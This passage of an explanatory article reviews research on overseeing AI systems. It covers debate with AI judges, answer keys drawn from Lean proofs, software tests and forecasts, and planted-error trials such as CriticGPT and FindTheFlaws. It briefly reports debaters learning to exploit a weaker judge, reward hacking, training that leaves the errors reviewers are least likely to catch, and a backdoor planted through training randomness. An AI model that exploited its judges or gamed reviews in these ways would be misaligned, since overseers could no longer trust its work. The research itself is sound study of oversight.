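The judges' score was macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well the judge identifies wrong ones. A judge who accepts everything gets zero for the wrong solutions, however often the proposer is right. The comparison condition was a consultancy in which the proposer defended its own solution.

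| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems each solves alone (%) | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74 and 65 | 14.0 |
| Programs | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68 and 59 | 1.4 |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65 and 52 | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63 and 13 | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61 and 29 | 15.7 |

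The three large gains are statistically significant, though the gain for programs fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In these three pairings, debate lowered the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 points and hardly changed how often the judge rejected correct solutions. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

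Elasky and colleagues hypothesise that the results depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and whether the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two, but five pairings are too few to show how much each condition contributes. The gap in ability between debaters and judge does not explain the results. On programs, the pairing with the widest gap gained nothing, while the one with the narrowest gained 14 points.

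Elasky and colleagues suggest checking two conditions before relying on debate, that the judge verifies what the critic says and that the critic is more accurate than the judge. Transcripts can show whether the first holds, but checking the second requires an answer key. Both can therefore be checked on programs and puzzles, but Elasky and colleagues say it is still untested whether the result holds for tasks that nobody can verify.

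Results from AI judges may not carry over to people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debates about unfamiliar science, with no hidden text, improved human judges' accuracy. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent (p = 0.068). Neither change is strong evidence by itself, but there is little sign of a consistent benefit. Both models also knew most of the answers before the debate, so they were poor stand-ins for people who started below 50 per cent.

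### Trusting a tested method on harder questions

Some researchers propose testing an oversight protocol on questions that people can answer and then trusting it on questions that they can't. This would take less new work than any other replacement for an answer key on superhuman tasks, since the experiments already exist. A team would sort answerable questions by difficulty, measure how the protocol's accuracy changes as they get harder, and, if accuracy stays high, use the protocol on questions harder than any it was tested on.

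*Automated alignment is harder than you think* examines the same idea as a way of training AI systems. It distinguishes the true task, which is what people want the system to do, from the training proxy, a related task that is easier to check. For example, the true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. Three things have to be true for training on the proxy to work:

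- Good performance on the proxy reliably indicates good performance on the true task.
- That link still holds when the system moves from training to real use.
- The performance itself also survives the move.

The paper treats the last two problems as less serious, because developers can keep training a system on the data it meets in use. The first is harder to address. If existing honesty tests don't measure honesty, a model could learn to predict their results perfectly without learning anything about how to detect dishonesty. Nobody can measure how closely the two tasks are related without some way to assess how well the model detects dishonesty.

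The same reasoning applies to a judge following a protocol, with answerable questions as the proxy and the superhuman task as the true task. A team can partly test the extrapolation by setting aside the hardest questions that have an answer key, predicting the protocol's accuracy on them from the easier ones, and then measuring it. The nine-task study amounts to a test of this kind, and half of the prediction failed. A success would support extrapolating one more step of similar size. But these tests can only use questions that some human can answer, so none of them tests the protocol on questions that no human can answer.

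Experiments on generalisation to closely related questions are not very reassuring. In one part of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people read a debate about one aspect of a topic and then answered a question about a different aspect. Their accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent. The paper interprets this as the benefit carrying over, but it reports a p-value of 1.0, so the rise is no evidence of a real effect. Elasky and colleagues also cite Engels and colleagues (2025), who measured oversight in four games and found that every protocol succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

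Bowman and colleagues aim for a method that works on the first attempt, which suggests a reply to the worry that nobody can check the last step. A team that had repeatedly achieved this, across many tasks and with increasingly capable models, would have evidence about its ability to tell when a method is reliable, which it would also need on a superhuman task. Bowman and colleagues claim only that such a record would suggest the techniques are adequate "in some important ways".

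Succeeding on the first attempt at many different tasks is a better test than a high score on one set of questions, provided that the team works without the key. A team that succeeds on the first attempt at 30 out of 30 different tasks can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 10 per cent on tasks drawn from the same population. That bound may not hold for tasks that no expert can check, because experts could confirm the success on all 30. Bowman and colleagues' experiment doesn't count as a first attempt without the key, because participants saw the answers as they went. Bowman and colleagues planned to let future participants practise on a different task instead, and Khan and colleagues later did something close to this by training judges on easy questions and withholding feedback on hard ones.

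Another reply is that a good protocol might fail safely. Michael and colleagues hope that when arguments become too complex to follow, judges will say they are unsure instead of confidently choosing the wrong answer. But in their debates, judges who were at least 95 per cent confident were right only 88 per cent of the time. Judges in the study by Khan and colleagues did better. After debates, they were at least 75 per cent confident in 65 per cent of their verdicts, and 94 per cent of those verdicts were right. Judges can evidently learn some caution, but these figures come from questions about stories. They don't show whether people would notice that a superhuman task was beyond them, and testing that would require an answer key.

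Training adds a further difficulty by changing the mistakes that judges face. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that when developers train a system for human approval, the surviving errors are those human reviewers are least likely to catch. The system may also make errors unlike any human's, which reviewers have no practice in spotting. Most debate experiments use models not trained to win debates, so they don't show how judges would cope with these errors. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes two recent studies that did train debaters. In one, by Wells and colleagues (2026), training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, led by Kenton, training through debate produced less reward hacking (scoring well without doing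 the task properly) than a standard method using AI feedback.

A good result on answerable questions is a reason to try a protocol on slightly harder ones, with some other check in place, but it is weak evidence that the protocol works on questions no human can answer. A bad result isn't conclusive either. Debate didn't help hurried judges who had the story in front of them, but it later helped judges who couldn't see it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes either developing a theory of generalisation good enough to predict when training on a proxy will work, or finding better ways to assess the true task. For experiments on the second approach, it suggests using research problems that scientists solved after a model's training data ended, so that experimenters have answers the model wasn't trained on.

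## Taking the key from machine checks and later events

Experimenters can test judges on questions that no untimed reader could answer if they can get the answer key another way. A computer can check a proof that is too long for anyone to read, a laboratory can test whether a compound is poisonous, and a company's next sales report will show whether a forecast of its sales was right. But the key may take months to arrive, and it can still be wrong.

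### A proof that nobody had understood

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he found with the company's AI model, Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The German news site KIberblick pointed out in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) that nobody had understood the proof at that point.

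Thomas Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic. A program called a kernel can then check the steps one by one, without anyone having to see why the argument works as a whole. Andrew Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independently written checker took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another took just over three minutes on 64. An untimed reader of QuALITY spent longer than either checker on a single story and its questions.

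The checker itself may be faulty, and Lean has had at least one bug that could have let it accept a false proof. The communities therefore ran several checkers, written in different programming languages. Two of these come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is consistent.

A checker can also fail to reach a verdict. Older versions of two checkers stopped because they did not support one of the definitions in Alpöge's proof, and Sutherland listed them as having declined, not as having rejected the proof. An experimenter who automates the answer key has to record declines separately from rejections, or some true claims will be marked false.

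### Confirming the formal statement

A kernel verifies that the code proves a particular formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement is the one they meant. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A natural-looking Lean version lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

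People would notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If the Lean version had accidentally covered only exponents divisible by four, it would be true and a kernel would accept a proof of it, but Fermat already proved that case in the seventeenth century.

The Riemann hypothesis is a favourable case. Its formal statement is one line: apart from the negative even integers, every zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part ½. The line was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, where experts had vetted it, so Alpöge could not choose a convenient wording. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

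Other statements take far more reading. The company Axiom recently had an AI system prove the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification.

The Lean code may also prove something other than the result it accompanies. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but an experimenter who entered all 290 in a key as "checked in Lean" would mislabel about 13 per cent of them.

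### Scoring a judge against a proof

An experimenter could use such a key by showing people an AI system's ordinary written argument for a theorem, asking whether the theorem is true, and scoring their answers against Lean's result. The effort of producing a formal proof is no longer the main obstacle. According to Hales, people spent about 20 work-years on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

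False claims are harder to supply than true ones. When a kernel rejects a proof, the proof has a gap, but the theorem may still be true. To enter a claim in the key as false, the experimenter needs a counterexample or a formal proof of its negation. The key therefore covers only claims that a person or an AI system has settled.

A theorem can also be true even if the argument the judge read for it is unsound. Elasky and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried debates on maths problems scored by the final answer. In one debate, the proposer's answer was right, but the critic accepted the crucial step without checking it. A judge who agreed with them would have scored a point for approving unchecked reasoning. In another, the proposer gave a wrong answer of 300 and the critic endorsed it. Elasky and colleagues decided that final answers were a poor key for studying oversight and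 left these problems out of their main experiments.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Software tests take much less effort than formal proofs. A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the output with what the test's writer expected, usually within seconds or minutes. It checks only the inputs the writer thought of, and it may enforce requirements that the programmer was never told about.

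Both kinds of error turned up in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports. A model receives the report and the project's code and must write a fix. The fix counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, many of which the project's developers wrote for their own fix. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 by having three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate tasks.

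That screening missed many flawed tasks. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details of the developers' fix. One set of tests would run only if the fix included a function named "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the task. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests covered features that the task did not describe. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

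OpenAI audited only tasks on which a strong model had struggled. Faulty tests are likely to be more common among these, just as wrong keys are more common in QuALITY's hard subset. The 59.4 per cent found faulty amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16 per cent of all 500.

When tests serve as the answer key, a model can pass an unfair test by remembering the original fix, even though a competent programmer could fail it. One task required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes.

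### Tests that accept wrong programs

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for the opposite error, faulty fixes that pass the tests. They ran stronger tests on 11,041 fixes from the 30 highest-ranked systems. All had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, but the stronger tests rejected 2,184, about one in five. In one case, the original tests tried only text passwords, so 25 fixes passed that could not handle a password stored as a number. The top system's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent, and it dropped to fifth place.

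Stronger tests can also reject sound fixes. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests before the main evaluation and, in 53 of the 500 tasks, found some that depended on particular behaviour of the developers' fix, which they revised or removed. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports a higher rate of wrong acceptances, with new tests overturning 26.8 per cent of fixes that had passed. But it counted a fix as wrong whenever a test could distinguish it from the developers' version, and a sound fix might also behave differently in a case the bug report didn't mention.

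*SWE-Proof* recommends replacing tests with a formal specification, so that a proof can rule out violations on every input, including those that tests would miss. People would still have to check that the specification expresses what the user wanted, as they do with the statement of a theorem.

Replacing one set of tasks with another has not solved the problem. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended a newer collection, SWE-Bench Pro. It later audited the collection and withdrew the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30 per cent of the 731 tasks were broken, some with tests that were too strict and others with tests that were too lax. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a corrected version that revises 102 tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow.

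### A judge who looks careless because the tests are wrong

Errors in the tests distort some measures of a judge more than others. Suppose an AI system writes 100 programs, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong. The tests reject seven of the right ones and accept six of the wrong ones. A perfect judge would agree with the tests on 87 programs. But the tests mark 31 programs as wrong (24 that are and seven that are not), and the judge would accept those seven. The experimenter would report a false positive rate of 7/31, or 23 per cent, even though the judge never accepts a faulty program.

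Elasky and colleagues had a similar problem in an earlier experiment with BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks. The AI judge accepted 30 per cent of the solutions that the tests marked as wrong when it saw only the solution, and 90 per cent after a debate. They traced the increase to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions, which had made debate look very harmful.

In one task, the instructions were to count both the start date and the end date, so 1 to 10 January should be ten days. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten and the judge endorsed them, but the tests required nine. A test in another task required three files with the same name in one folder, which no real file system allows.

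Elasky and colleagues then used the debate transcripts to fix the task collection. Language models read each transcript with the task and its tests and flagged problems in 646 tasks, or 57 per cent. After further review, the team changed 768 tasks and excluded four. The process independently found nine of ten faults that users had already reported publicly, which suggests that it catches real problems. The 57 per cent figure is rougher because language models did most of the reviewing and the team compared them with a stronger model on only five transcripts.

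Elasky and colleagues argue that errors in the key hurt debate more than other protocols, because debaters have a reason to bring up any mismatch between the instructions and the tests. Such errors could therefore change how the protocols rank.

### What separated the debates that helped

For their main study, Elasky and colleagues chose collections with better answer keys: programming problems with extra tests, and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which count as solved only if every square of the answer matches a hidden grid. Debate helped on three of the five model pairings. On the other two, the study could have missed gains of up to about 3 to 5 points.

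The debater models solved 60 to 74 per cent of the problems, but their accuracy was 76 to 91 per cent when they only had to say whether a given solution was right. Checking was easier than solving in all five pairings, so this difference can't explain why only three of them gained.

The difference was what Elasky and colleagues call a "usable advantage", meaning that the critic was more accurate than the unaided judge and the judge checked the critic's claims. To see whether judges were checking, the researchers reviewed transcripts with correct verdicts and recorded how often the judge had worked through the problem itself.

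| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Judge checked, consultancy (%) | Judge checked, debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 99 | 98 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 88 | 91 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Programs | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 82 | 31 |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 67 | 53 |

Only the first three pairings gained. In the fourth, once there was a critic, the judge largely stopped checking and repeated the critic's opinion. The final scores hardly changed, so an experimenter who saw only those would have missed this.

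Adding a second consultant, who wrote and defended a separate solution, did not significantly improve the judge's score, so the benefit of debate didn't come just from more computing or more text. Replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger Qwen3.5-122B raised the score after consultancy from 69 to 81, while the score after debate stayed at about 84. The gain from debate therefore shrank from 14 points to about 3. With a simpler prompt, it shrank to 2, which was not statistically significant. Debate seems to have raised a weak judge only to roughly the level of the critic.

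That is still useful for oversight, where the judge is weak by assumption, but it means that the critic's accuracy limits the result.

### Waiting for the answer

The answer key for a forecasting question comes from later events. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which people and AI systems give probabilities for the same questions. One question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver worldwide in the first quarter of 2026. Forecasters can't look up the result when they answer, however much time they have. Metaculus publishes in advance the criteria for settling each question. The remaining errors in the key come mostly from unclear criteria or disputed facts, and Metaculus left questions with such problems out of its comparison of people with AI.

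The 2026 results show why human forecasts would no longer work as the answer key here. In the spring tournament, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 1.25 points per question over 99 shared questions, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.37 to 4.87. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer gap was 0.26 points, indistinguishable from a tie (p = 0.935). Scoring the AI systems against the professionals' forecasts would have counted every difference against the AI, even where the AI was closer to the truth.

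A single event is little evidence of whether a probability was right. Suppose events in some group happen 70 per cent of the time, and one judge always says 70 per cent while another always says 60. The first judge's Brier score is better by only 0.01 on average, while the difference on any one question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The expected gap reaches twice its standard error only after around 340 questions. With QuALITY, by contrast, one entry in the key is enough to mark one answer right or wrong.

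The delay is a bigger problem for experiments in which people learn as they go. Bowman and colleagues could show participants the right answer after every question. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, the main tournament repeats every four months and a smaller one every two weeks. A team that revised its protocol after each tournament would need more than three years for ten revisions with the main one, or about five months with the smaller one. The professionals' lead over AI systems shrank from 20 points to about one in less than a year, so a protocol tuned on last year's AI forecasters may not suit this year's.

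Researchers can avoid waiting for an outcome by using events that have already happened, as long as the AI system did not see the outcome in training and cannot search for it. They can also choose questions that resolve quickly, but then they learn little about judgements whose consequences take years to appear.

Laboratory experiments cause similar delays, and faulty measurements or a badly designed comparison can make their results wrong. Also, if a judge rejects an AI system's proposed experiment and nobody runs it, there is no result to show whether the rejection was a mistake. To measure that kind of error, the experimenter would have to run some of the rejected proposals.

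### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

Elasky and colleagues ultimately want to improve oversight of work that has no test suite, such as planning research and designing experiments. They see programs and puzzles as a way to calibrate a method, and say they have not tested whether the method also works for such work.

The experiment by Elasky and colleagues gives reasons for optimism. Their judges could see the whole problem, so debate did more than pass on hidden evidence, which is its role when the judge cannot read the story. Some of the judges could also solve few of the puzzles alone. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5 per cent, but it benefited from a critic. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic could also help with a research proposal, by pointing out a hidden assumption or a confounding factor that the judge would have missed. With machine-checked keys, researchers can also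 test a protocol on mathematics that no person yet understands, which answers one objection to extrapolating from easier questions.

The case against is that the features that make a task easy to score may also make debate work. A critic can name an input that breaks a program or point to a square that doesn't fit a puzzle's rule, and the judge can check either claim in a few steps. If a critic objects that an experiment doesn't measure honesty, the judge may have no comparable way to check. The judge might then just repeat the critic's opinion, as the gpt-oss judge did even though it could have checked.

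The second argument seems stronger because it follows from the condition that Elasky and colleagues found. To test it, researchers could separate programs whose faults a short example reveals from those whose faults take a long argument to explain, such as a program that gives right answers but becomes too slow on very large inputs. Machine tests would still supply the key for both groups. If debate helped only with the first group, that would be a reason to doubt that it will help where no short example exists.

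## Planting known errors in answers nobody can fully check

It may be impossible to check a research plan with a program or against later events. But an experimenter who can't tell whether the plan is sound can still insert one known error and see whether judges find it.

Jan Leike, who in 2023 co-led OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman AI, presented this idea in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* as a randomised controlled trial with "perturbed" answers. He credited it to a colleague whose name the transcript gives as "William Sonius". This is almost certainly William Saunders, a lead author of the study Leike went on to cite as an example. The trial works like this:

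1. The experimenter takes a real question and a real answer, such as an AI system's reply to a user.
2. Somebody makes a second version of the answer with a flaw added, and records what the flaw is.
3. Each judge sees one of the two versions, chosen at random.
4. The judge says whether the answer is flawed and, if so, where.
5. The experimenter compares how often judges find the added flaw with and without the protocol.

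Suppose an AI system proposes an experiment to test whether a model is honest, and researchers plant an error in it by reusing the model's training questions as the test. A reader can see that this change harms the experiment without knowing whether the original would have worked.

In the 2023 interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike told Daniel Filan that he preferred planting known errors to sandwiching because experts are sometimes wrong, and alignment researchers disagree too much to supply an answer key for their own field. He said sandwiching also fails if the judges know too little. In a preliminary experiment, people who couldn't program didn't know what to ask an assistant that was supposed to help them find bugs.

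### What the partial key can score

The answer key for a trial with a planted error records where that error is and which version is worse, but not whether either version is right.

Comparing verdicts on the original and altered answers shows whether judges notice the planted flaw. Suppose judges call 40 per cent of the originals flawed and 70 per cent of the altered answers. Nobody knows how many of the complaints about the originals are justified, but because judges were randomly assigned a version, the extra 30 points must come from the alteration. Judges would have accepted 60 per cent of the altered answers without the planted flaw, so it changed their verdict on about half of those. Without the originals for comparison, a judge who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

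A key that lists only the planted errors can't measure false alarms, because a judge who complains about something else may have imagined a problem or found a real one. A protocol can therefore score higher by producing more complaints, so the experimenter should report how many complaints judges made as well as how many planted errors they found.

### Misleading summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) used planted flaws to test whether AI-written criticism helps people check summaries. Each summary answered a question about one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. For each question, a model wrote one summary and a person wrote two, one honest and one with a serious flaw that was hard to spot. The person also recorded the intended flaw.

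Other people then listed as many faults as they could in one of the summaries. Half of them also saw eight criticisms written by a model. With the model's help, people found faults in 78 per cent of the model-written summaries, compared with 54 per cent without it. They may have been checking better, or accepting bad criticisms. The researchers point out that a misleading criticism of a good answer can look like a good criticism of a poor one.

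People found the planted flaw 45 per cent of the time with help and 27 per cent without, each with a standard error of five points. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71 per cent of the assisted criticisms valid and 73 per cent of the unassisted ones, so the extra criticisms were about as valid as the rest.

These readers had no time limit and were told to take long enough to cover every possible criticism at least 90 per cent of the time. Those working alone still missed nearly three quarters of the planted flaws. A team that relied on their thoroughness, without planting flaws, would not have known how much they missed.

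The study differs from Leike's trial in that its writers composed a whole misleading summary instead of changing one thing in an existing answer. The two human versions could therefore differ in ways besides the recorded flaw. This matters little for the main result, which depends on whether people found that flaw.

### Bugs inserted into code

OpenAI later used planted flaws to train a critic as well as to test it. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors were also supposed to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers then trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write criticisms that people rated highly.

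Contractors often disagreed about which of two criticisms of ordinary poor code was better. They agreed much more often when they had a description of an inserted bug to check against.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and took about 50 minutes per answer. People working with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive reviews than people working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did by itself.

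These models are far behind those of late 2026, so their detection rates are of historical interest. The comparison between inserted and natural bugs is still useful because it tests the assumption that judges who find one kind will also find the other.

### FindTheFlaws

A researcher who wants to test a protocol on planted flaws no longer has to start from scratch. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, published five collections of long answers in which experts had marked the errors. They got the errors in several ways:

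- For 95 problems in mathematics and related subjects, GPT-4 inserted an error into an expert's solution, and the researchers checked that it was where the model had said.
- For 191 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4 drafted solutions that argued for a wrong answer. Experts, most with PhDs, revised most of them so that a non-expert with internet access might still believe them.
- For half of 648 programming problems, GPT-4 added a bug to a working program. The researchers kept only bugs that the original tests caught and that GPT-4 itself then missed.
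- For 319 medical exam questions, two clinicians assessed GPT-4's own answers, of which the researchers had chosen 80 per cent to be wrong.
- For 113 questions on law, surgery and Lojban, models argued for both the right and the wrong option, and at least two experts checked every sentence.

The medical and legal errors therefore arose as models tried to answer or to argue a case, not from edits to sound answers. This makes them a useful comparison for the planted errors.

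The published version, *FindTheFlaws* (2026), tests whether models can name the error in a flawed answer. A Claude model checked whether each description of the error matched the expert's.

| Material | Best model names the error (%) | Comparison (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 80.4 | 34.4 |
| Science | 69.1 | 78.5 |
| Mathematics | 87.4 | 90.5 |
| Arguments about programs | 76.8 | 59.6 |
| Law | 81.9 | 58.7 |
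| Lojban | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Surgery | 81.9 | 84.6 |

The comparison figures are human experts' scores, except in science and mathematics, where OpenAI's o3 model described the first error after being shown both the correct and the flawed solution. Even then, its description matched the expert's on only 78.5 per cent of the science questions. The partial key evidently contains errors too, because people and models can disagree about where a planted flaw begins.

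Recognising that an answer is flawed is also easier than explaining why. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error. The hardest items were arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for bad reasons. The best model identified the fault in 40.1 per cent of these, and human experts in 26.4 per cent. An experiment that scores only whether an answer is judged correct or flawed would not measure this difference.

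The strongest models in these tests date from 2025, so newer ones would probably do better. The collections are still useful when the judge is a weaker model, but experts can answer their questions. Researchers can use them to develop a protocol before trying it on answers that nobody can check.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

Planted flaws can also help estimate how many natural flaws the judges missed, a method software engineers call error seeding. It resembles estimating the number of fish in a lake by releasing some marked fish and seeing what share of them turns up in the next catch.

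Suppose an experimenter plants 40 flaws in a set of answers. Judges find 30 of them, along with 15 other flaws that turn out to be real. They have found 75 per cent of the planted flaws. If they found natural flaws at the same rate, the 15 are 75 per cent of the total, which is

15 / 0.75 = 20.

About five natural flaws would then remain. More generally, if judges find s of S planted flaws and n natural ones, the estimated number of natural flaws is

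N = n / (r × s/S),

where r is the chance of finding a natural flaw divided by the chance of finding a planted one. The first calculation assumed r = 1. If natural flaws are half as easy to find, r = 0.5, the judges found only 37.5 per cent of them, and N = 15 / 0.375 = 40. The same results would then mean that 25 flaws remain instead of five.

The uncertainty about r matters more than sampling error. With 40 planted flaws, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the judges' detection rate is about 60 to 86 per cent, which puts the total between roughly 17 and 25 if r = 1. Planting more flaws would narrow that range but not reduce the uncertainty about r.

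Someone also has to confirm that the 15 unplanted flaws are real. In the study by Saunders and colleagues, about 71 per cent of assisted criticisms were valid. If the same share of the 15 were real, the estimate would fall from 20 to about 14.

Comparing two protocols requires a weaker assumption. Natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones, as long as they are harder to the same degree under both protocols. Then a protocol that finds twice as many planted flaws as the other will also find twice as many natural ones.

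### Planted flaws may be easier than natural ones

McAleese and colleagues found that inserted bugs were more severe and harder to catch than natural ones. If that held for all natural bugs, error seeding would overestimate their number. But the comparison included only natural bugs that a human rater had already noticed, which were bound to be relatively easy to catch, so it doesn't measure r for the bugs that nobody noticed.

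An experimenter can test whether planted and natural flaws are equally hard to find by repeating the estimate as judges spend more time. Suppose that after ten minutes judges have found 28 of the 40 planted flaws and seven natural ones, which gives an estimate of 10 natural flaws in total. After an hour they have found 30 and 15, which gives 20. If both kinds were equally hard to find, the estimate should have stayed about the same. The increase shows that natural flaws take longer to find, so even 20 is probably too low. This check won't reveal flaws that no judge would find however long they spent.

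Another check is to use a task with a complete answer key. McAleese and colleagues showed contractors two solutions to a competitive programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed because of naturally occurring bugs. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the right one and couldn't run the code. Criticism from an early version of the critic, which was trained on planted bugs, did not significantly improve their choices. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2024 talk, Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'" because the data were noisy. The researchers suspect that the bugs were too hard, since they had sampled many solutions to get one that passed and then asked for only one criticism.

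The condition for comparing protocols can also fail. CriticGPT was trained on inserted bugs and learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among them. Without an additional search for longer criticisms, it missed far fewer inserted bugs than ChatGPT, but its criticism of code with natural bugs could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. ChatGPT had more training, and CriticGPT did beat a version trained on a similar scale. But a team with only the inserted-bug results would have had no reason to expect the ranking to change on natural bugs. Experimenters should therefore keep some kinds of planted flaw out of training and use them only for testing.

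### Judges may spot the tampering

An audience member at Leike's first talk objected that judges might detect the editing instead of the flaw. An altered sentence may differ in style from the text around it, and an AI assistant may recognise when a model has been asked to spoil an answer. Leike agreed that removing such clues could be difficult.

McAleese and colleagues tested whether obvious clues gave away the inserted bugs by training models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models did poorly, and larger ones did better. This rules out the most trivial giveaways, but it doesn't show whether the larger models understood the bugs or picked up subtler signs of editing.

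Asking judges to name the flaw helps, since someone who only senses that a passage is odd can't explain what is wrong with it. An experimenter can also add a third version with a harmless edit. If judges reject this version more often than the original, they are reacting to the editing.

Judges may also behave differently when they expect flaws. Partway through the medical work for *FindTheFlaws*, the researchers began telling clinicians that the model got only 20 per cent of such questions right. One clinician's agreement with the answer key then rose from 45.6 to 57.6 per cent, but the others' hardly changed. The comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that a judge who knows half the answers contain a planted error may search harder than someone checking ordinary output. The trial would then overstate how many flaws people catch in practice.

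### The original may already be wrong

Leike's trial allows for flaws in the original answer, but some ways of scoring it count the original as correct, so a judge who finds a real flaw there loses a point. OpenAI's experience suggests that this would happen often. When CriticGPT reported a problem in ChatGPT training answers that a human had rated "flawless", a second person with access to the criticism agreed in 24 per cent of cases that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without such criticism, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers.

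The safer rule is to score judges only on whether they find the planted flaw, and never to count a complaint about the original answer as a mistake. A high rate of specific complaints about the original answers suggests that many of them are flawed, and the experimenter can have someone check the complaints.

An alteration may not do what the experimenter intended. In four of the mathematics problems in *FindTheFlaws*, the corrupted solution still reached the right answer by coincidence. The researchers could tell because they knew the answers. If an argument already contains an unnoticed error, changing a step might correct it. On a task nobody can check, the experimenter can say only that the altered version is very probably worse.

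### Nobody can plant an error they cannot imagine

Leike's 2022 post *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* describes how somebody who controls only the random numbers used in training a model can give it a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Someone who doesn't know about this attack would see nothing wrong when reviewing the training code, and wouldn't think to plant the attack in a trial.

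Such errors may be common in AI-generated research if AI systems make mistakes unlike any human's, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts. Error seeding can't detect this problem. Suppose a set of answers contains 20 natural flaws as easy to find as the planted ones, and 30 that no judge would recognise. Judges find 15 of the first group and none of the second. The estimate is 20, but the true number is 50. The estimate also stays at about 20 as judges spend more time, so the earlier check doesn't reveal the missing flaws. The experimenter learns of the other 30 only if they cause a visible failure or somebody independently discovers the new kind of error.

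### Having AI write the flaws

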